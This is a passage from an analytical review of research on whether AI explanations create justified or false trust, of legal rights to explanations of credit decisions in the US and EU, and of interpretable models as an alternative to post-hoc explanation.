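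Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of explanations from language models. They gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from a model called DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers, and the others also saw one of the following:

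- R1's full written reasoning.
- A summary of that reasoning.
- An argument for the answer, which another model wrote afterwards.
- Arguments for and against the answer, also from another model.

| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
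| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this very well. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more correct answers than those who saw only the answers, and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong answers was as large as it was for people who saw both sides. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about four points.

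Palod and colleagues measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was lowest for people who saw two-sided arguments, at 40.9 percent, and highest for people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent. The researchers attribute the higher figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each acceptance rate for wrong answers has a margin of error of at least ten points. That rate was lowest for the two-sided format, which makes the format a reasonable candidate for a larger trial, but this trial is too small to establish its advantage.

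Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83.0 percent of the time for the one-sided arguments and only 56.5 percent of the time for R1's own reasoning. The one-sided arguments came from a different model, which had no access to R1's internals. People's sense that they understand a model is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful to it.

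In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice faults in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 people judged one example, which consisted of a picture and a short description of a moral situation, followed by a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some contained an error the researchers had planted.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
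|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest errors to notice, and trust fell only slightly when the reasoning contained one. The misleading explanations in the bail study also worked by omission, leaving out race and gender. The students in that study were in a worse position than Park and colleagues' participants, who could work out what was missing by looking at the picture and the description. A confident tone cut the odds of someone reporting an error by almost 40 percent, but it had little effect on how much people said they trusted the model.

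Some people hardly read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In most groups, the suggestion came with an explanation based on feature scores. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation, and 87 percent of the people shown it did not follow the instruction. In 44.8 percent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

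The hidden instruction was a severe test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's initial choice and they had little reason to read on. Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's own 73 percent. The increase is evidence that the suggestions helped, but it includes people who got no explanations, so it isn't evidence that the explanations did.

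The form of an explanation can also affect how much people trust it. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners who examined chest X-rays with an AI system. Explanations in words caused significant overreliance, and adding saliency maps reduced it. A language model's fluent, one-sided text may therefore be riskier than a picture of the same evidence. The study doesn't show whether either kind of explanation described the AI system's real reasons.

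### People who see conflicting or changing explanations

None of these experiments tests multiplicity or instability directly. In the bail study, which comes closest to testing multiplicity, the share of people who trusted the model ranged from 10 to 88 percent depending on which of three high-fidelity explanations they saw, but each person saw only one. The practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study did see conflicting explanations of the same prediction, but the researchers asked which explanation they would rely on, not whether the conflict lowered their trust in the model.

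Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, showed people conflicting explanations from two models. The task was to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake, which people find very hard without help. The main model was 87 percent accurate in general, and a second one was 79 percent accurate. The researchers chose 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed, including eight that the main model got wrong. The 178 participants saw the main model's prediction in one of four ways:

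- With no explanation.
- With the words that supported it highlighted.
- With those words, plus the second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting that.
- With the words for and against it, all from the main model.

People who saw the second model's view followed the main model's mistakes significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting words. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. They also followed fewer mistakes than people who saw only the main model's evidence for and against, so the extra words can't fully explain the improvement. Supporting words alone did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

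It isn't clear that the second explanation made the difference. Participants in that group also learned that another model had made the opposite prediction, and nobody saw that prediction without its explanation. The opposite prediction alone might have made them cautious. The situation Reingold and colleagues studied also differs from multiplicity, where the prediction is the same and only the reasons differ. An applicant who learns that two models made opposite predictions about her loan has a reason to doubt the refusal. If she hears that one refusal has two different main reasons, she might doubt the model, the explanation method or neither.

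*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) asked participants how developers should handle several equally good models and found that participants had strong preferences. To keep the experiment simple, the researchers left out explanations of how the models made their decisions. They suggest that future studies test how different explanations affect people's views of fairness.

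There is even less evidence on instability. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), participants watched a model learn a rule, and some also saw which two pixels mattered most to its predictions. Of the people who saw no explanations, 35 percent believed that the model had learned the correct rule, compared with 65 percent of those who saw the explanations move towards that rule. It made sense for people to pay attention to these changes because they reflected changes in the model, which is not the case with instability.

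No experiment seems to have tested how people react to instability itself. Researchers could easily do this by showing participants two nearly identical loan applications with the same result but different main reasons, then measuring whether they trust the model less. In practice, though, an applicant or a loan officer usually sees only one explanation for each case, so they would rarely have the chance to notice the instability.

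### Where explanations helped

Explanations can improve decisions. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested 501 people on mushroom picking, where trusting a wrong AI prediction can be fatal. They compared three kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM maps, which highlight parts of the photograph; concepts the network had detected; and similar photographs of known mushrooms.

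The similar photographs improved people's decisions the most, probably because people can compare them with the mushroom themselves, without having to trust an account of how the network works. Explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a correct one. The effects varied from one mushroom to another, and Humer and colleagues warn that established methods such as Grad-CAM may help users less than expected.

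Specialists have benefited too. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments on people doing their normal work. Factory workers checked electronic products for defects in 9,600 assessments, and radiologists checked chest X-rays for lung lesions in 5,650. Both groups did better with an explainable AI system than with a black box. In the factory, the median error rate with explanations was about a fifth of the rate without them.

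These are strong results, and they don't conflict with the bail study. The experiments measured whether people reached the right answer about a mushroom, a product or a lung. A highlighted patch can help with that by directing their attention to the right place, even if the model relied on something else. The law students had to judge the model itself, with only the explanation as evidence. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender uses race is in the same position.

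People can also make better decisions without trusting the AI more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. Visual explanations improved visitors' decisions but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the AI.

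## Decisions about people: legal reasons and interpretable models

A lender that refuses a loan decides which explanation the applicant sees, as the researchers did in the trust experiments. It picks the explanation method, the settings and the people it compares the applicant with. The applicant gets a short list of reasons and can't tell whether other reasonable choices would have produced a different list.

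*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can't protect people in this position. In a cooperative setting, such as a team debugging its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, the two sides' interests conflict. The applicant may want evidence of discrimination, while the lender wants to give reasons that she can't use against it.

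A legal right to an explanation is only useful if the explanation is true, since a false one won't help anyone contest a decision or do better next time. But Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model's decision generally has many plausible explanations and no single true one. A lender can therefore choose the explanation that suits it without lying, and a court would struggle to show that another was more correct.

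### What the lender can vary

Bordt and colleagues point out that a lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data. Different methods and settings often give different main reasons, and even a single method can produce many explanations to choose from. On the German Credit dataset, with a common type of black-box model, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

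Explanations can differ between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ for a patient who got the same prediction from both. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that reversed a boosted-tree model's decision also reversed the same decision by a logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model and a random forest had similarly low error, but the linear model had many counterfactuals that changed only one measurement and the random forest had none.

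The choice of reference data can change which feature SHAP credits for a prediction. In a toy example with two groups of people, SHAP attributed one person's prediction almost entirely to one feature when the reference data contained only her own group, and almost entirely to another when it contained everybody.

None of this involves tampering. Researchers have built models designed to fool LIME and SHAP, and an inspector who read the code might catch such a trick. She would find it much harder to object to a lender's choice of model type or sample of past customers.

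### How far the argument holds

Lenders and applicants share some interests. A lender makes money from people who repay, so it gains if a refused applicant pays off some debt and comes back as a better risk. Their interests clash most when the real reason for a refusal could expose the lender to a lawsuit. Bordt and colleagues also point out that an explanation builds justified trust only if the two sides keep dealing with each other, because then a false explanation can hurt whoever gave it later. An applicant usually gets one letter, so the lender has more to lose by misleading a regulator who inspects it every year.

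When two lists of scores use different baselines, neither can be called more correct than the other. But a lender that tells a regulator its model ignores race is making a false statement if changing the race field changes the model's decisions. And once a law fixes the method, the settings and the comparison, the scores for a given model are fixed too, apart from computational error. The lender's freedom to choose an explanation therefore depends partly on how much the law leaves open.

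Bordt and colleagues advise a regulator who can run the model to ignore the lender's explanations. She would have to query the model even to check that an explanation has anything to do with it, and if she can query it, she can test its decisions directly. She could, for example, compare approval rates between groups using data she chooses. This is good advice for a regulator, though Bordt and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish what such queries can reveal. It doesn't help the applicant, who can't run the model and has to rely on the letter alone to decide which entries on her form to check.

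### The reasons in a US refusal notice

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B implements it. The official commentary on Regulation B, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

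In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, published two circulars confirming that the duty to give reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the Act and the official commentary did not change. A 2026 rule removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a policy that looked neutral could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others. The rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

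The commentary doesn't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The two methods can produce different notices. For example, the weighted-sum model from earlier adds 4 points of risk for each £1,000 of debt and 15 for each late payment, and subtracts 0.8 for each £1,000 of income. The refused applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has made two late payments. Her earlier SHAP scores compare her with the average applicant. Suppose people who only just qualify on average earn £35,000, owe £10,000 and have made two late payments, which puts them exactly at the limit of 50 percent.

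| Points of risk from | Late payments | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with all applicants | 18 | 16 | 8 |
| Comparison with those who just qualified | 0 | 8 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and debt under the first method, and debt and income under the second. Both notices would be accurate, and the official commentary includes both methods.

### A procedure from Wells Fargo

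Researchers at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, proposed a procedure for writing these notices when the model is more complicated, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Shanklin and colleagues use it to show which choices decide the reasons. The procedure has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that make sense to an applicant. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
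2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values, one at a time, and record how much each switch raises the predicted risk. A factor's score is its average effect over every possible order, as in SHAP, but with a single profile in place of background data.
4. Name the factors with the highest scores.

The procedure measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.

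The bank's researchers discuss several reference profiles, and their illustration uses one at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think a profile close to the approval threshold is easier to justify. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and Congress also meant it to show people where they fell short. Comparing her with somebody who qualified easily can draw her attention to differences she doesn't need to close.

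They find it harder to decide how to treat joint effects. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Score under the procedure | Fall in log-odds from fixing only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
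| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and inquiries. Yet fixing the utilisation figure alone would help the applicant more than fixing either of them. If her predicted risk were 90 percent, fixing utilisation would lower it to 14 percent, compared with 31 percent for fixing delinquency. If the utilisation figure were wrong in her credit file, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

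The main reason also depends on how the lender groups the factors. If it combined credit history and utilisation into one factor, that factor would score 4 and rank first.

A lender could instead rank factors by what fixing each one alone would achieve. But if a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor is blamed for it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement. They conclude that the purposes of the notice support a reference profile near the limit, and that anyone who splits joint effects this way must still justify it.

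This criticism is more useful than saying that explanations are arbitrary, because it separates a choice that the law's purpose can largely settle from one that it can't. A regulator could act on the first choice immediately by specifying the reference profile.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Bordt and colleagues reviewed the law in 2022, lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR explicitly mentions such an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding in the way the articles are. Bordt and colleagues expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide.

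It did so in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

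That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, but with 100 counterfactuals to choose from, the company still decides which ones to tell the customer about. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these were still under negotiation when separate changes to the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026.

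Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a second right. When an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

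It is less clear when anyone can use this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which don't include Article 86, so on its face Article 86 has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a lending model as high-risk are in the postponed sections and don't apply until 2 December 2027. The amended Act doesn't specify how Article 86 works in the meantime. Under a transitional clause, the Act applies to most high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III takes effect only if their design changes significantly after that date. A lender that doesn't significantly change its current model might therefore stay outside Article 86 for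 years.

| | Must the reasons be what the model used? | Must they be causes in the world? | Must they tell the person how to get a different decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal notices | Yes | No | No, though helping people improve is one purpose |
| GDPR, as the court reads it | Yes | No | No, though what would have changed the result may be enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not expressly | No | No |

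None of the three requires an explanation to reach a particular fidelity score. If a US lender wrote its refusal notices from a rule list like the one that hid race in the bail experiment, it would break the law whenever race was a principal reason for a refusal, however high the list's fidelity. Enforcing the law would be difficult because someone would first have to discover that the notices left out race.

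### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would avoid the problem by not using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. If the model is a short list of rules, a lender can tell a rejected applicant which rule led to the refusal, without having to check whether a second model describes the first one correctly.

Her main example is an alternative to COMPAS. An algorithm searched for the best short rule list and found one that predicts a new arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It predicts about as well as COMPAS. Anyone reading the list can see that it uses sex and age, which many people would object to.

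Rudin thinks there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data are a table of meaningful features. If many different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore proposes that nobody deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well. She also objects that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere.

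### Whether a false explanation can be a good one

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers this last argument by comparing explanations with idealisations in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the assumption helps people see what matters. Other distortions do harm. In 2021 the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution as if road emissions spread only five kilometres, while farm emissions travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

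On the account that Sullivan applies, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. She turns this into possible tests. One requires the explanation to give the same output as the black box $b$ for every input, which is perfect fidelity. Another looks at the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If $X$ is the full set of features and $I$ is the irrelevant ones, then

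$$b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subseteq I$$

so removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features should leave the decision unchanged. This resembles the sufficiency test, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide what "removing" a feature means. But it catches errors that fidelity misses, such as the missing income in the lender's first rule list.

Sullivan is right that an explanation can be false without being bad, but she finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods are all prone to fail as idealisations. Sometimes this is because a method suited to one purpose is used for another. If the biggest influence on a refusal was the applicant's gender, advice on what she could change will not mention it, so the advice could be usable and still hide the discrimination. And while a physicist knows where the gas law stops working, an applicant doesn't know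 which parts of a refusal notice are simplified.

So Sullivan's reply refutes the claim that every explanation of a black box is unacceptable, but it gives a lender little to rely on today.

### What interpretable models cost

Rudin's proposal applies only where an interpretable model performs as well as a black box, so its scope depends on how often that happens. In comparisons by Bordt and colleagues, linear regression did about as well as a random forest on both the diabetes and the breast cancer data, which fits her view. But these are small medical datasets, and most patients could not follow a linear formula with 30 measurements. These results also can't establish how much performance a bank with hundreds of features and millions of customers would lose by switching to an interpretable model.

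Small losses of accuracy can matter at that scale. For a lender that decides 100,000 applications a year, losing one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. Some of these reject people whom a better model would have accepted, and their interests count too. Rudin's rule doesn't cover this case because the simple model performs slightly worse, so someone has to judge whether reasons that people can check are worth the extra mistakes.

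With images and free text, the gap is usually too wide for this kind of trade-off. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods but thinks organisations that already depend on language models can no longer choose an interpretable model instead: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree."

Leonelli proposes having a language model extract the facts of a case and a Bayesian network make the decision. In a benefits office, for example, the language model would extract facts such as a claimant's income, residency and employment status from her documents. The Bayesian network, a diagram of variables whose links carry explicit probabilities, would then determine whether she qualifies. Experts would write the network beforehand, and it would send inconsistent facts back to the language model to recheck. A claimant could challenge a particular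 link in the diagram, which she can't do with a list of SHAP scores.

This design has not been tested experimentally, and Leonelli says that translating between ordinary language and the network's variables is unsolved. The old problem could also return in that translation. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's inferences will be valid but based on the wrong income, and the claimant will want to know why the language model misread it.

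### An interpretable language model

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs tried to make the language model itself interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. They then placed a layer of these concepts just before the model's output. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder the concepts don't capture.

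The training also prepares Steerling-8B for the unusual inputs that deletion tests create, because the model learns by filling in masked words and so routinely sees text with words missing.

The team measured how the concept layer affects performance by training models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that stayed the same as they got bigger. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Since their extra training could explain part of that gap, the comparison with and without the layer is better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, and it is encouraging.

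But the concept layer covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer, as hard to interpret as any other, determines which concepts are active. If the concept "unreliable borrower" contributed to an answer, a user could see by how much and reduce its influence, but the sum would not show her why the model applied it to this applicant. Madsen and colleagues also trace outputs back to input words and training data, which would help, but those traces are again attributions. This kind of interpretability improves on explaining a model that was not designed to be explained, but it is still far from a rule list that a judge can read out in court.

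### Interpretable models have rivals too

A lender that uses an interpretable model can still choose which features it relies on, because equally accurate formulas can use entirely different ones, as the form-only and bank-only income models did. A lender that wanted to avoid awkward questions could search through many simple models and keep the one with the most innocent-looking features. Rudin's argument that a simple model probably exists depends on there being many good models, so the conditions that support it also give the lender more models to choose from.

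The reasons in a refusal notice can also depend on the comparison used. Even with the weighted-sum formula, which is as readable as a model can be, one officially acceptable comparison gave late payments as the reason and the other gave debt.

An interpretable model lets other people check more, but only if the lender shows it to them. A regulator who has the formula can see every feature in it, and an applicant who has it can work out both comparisons and find the easiest way to qualify. But a company can keep a three-line rule list secret as easily as a neural network, and neither the US rules on refusal notices nor the GDPR ruling requires it to publish the model. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the two sides have opposing interests.
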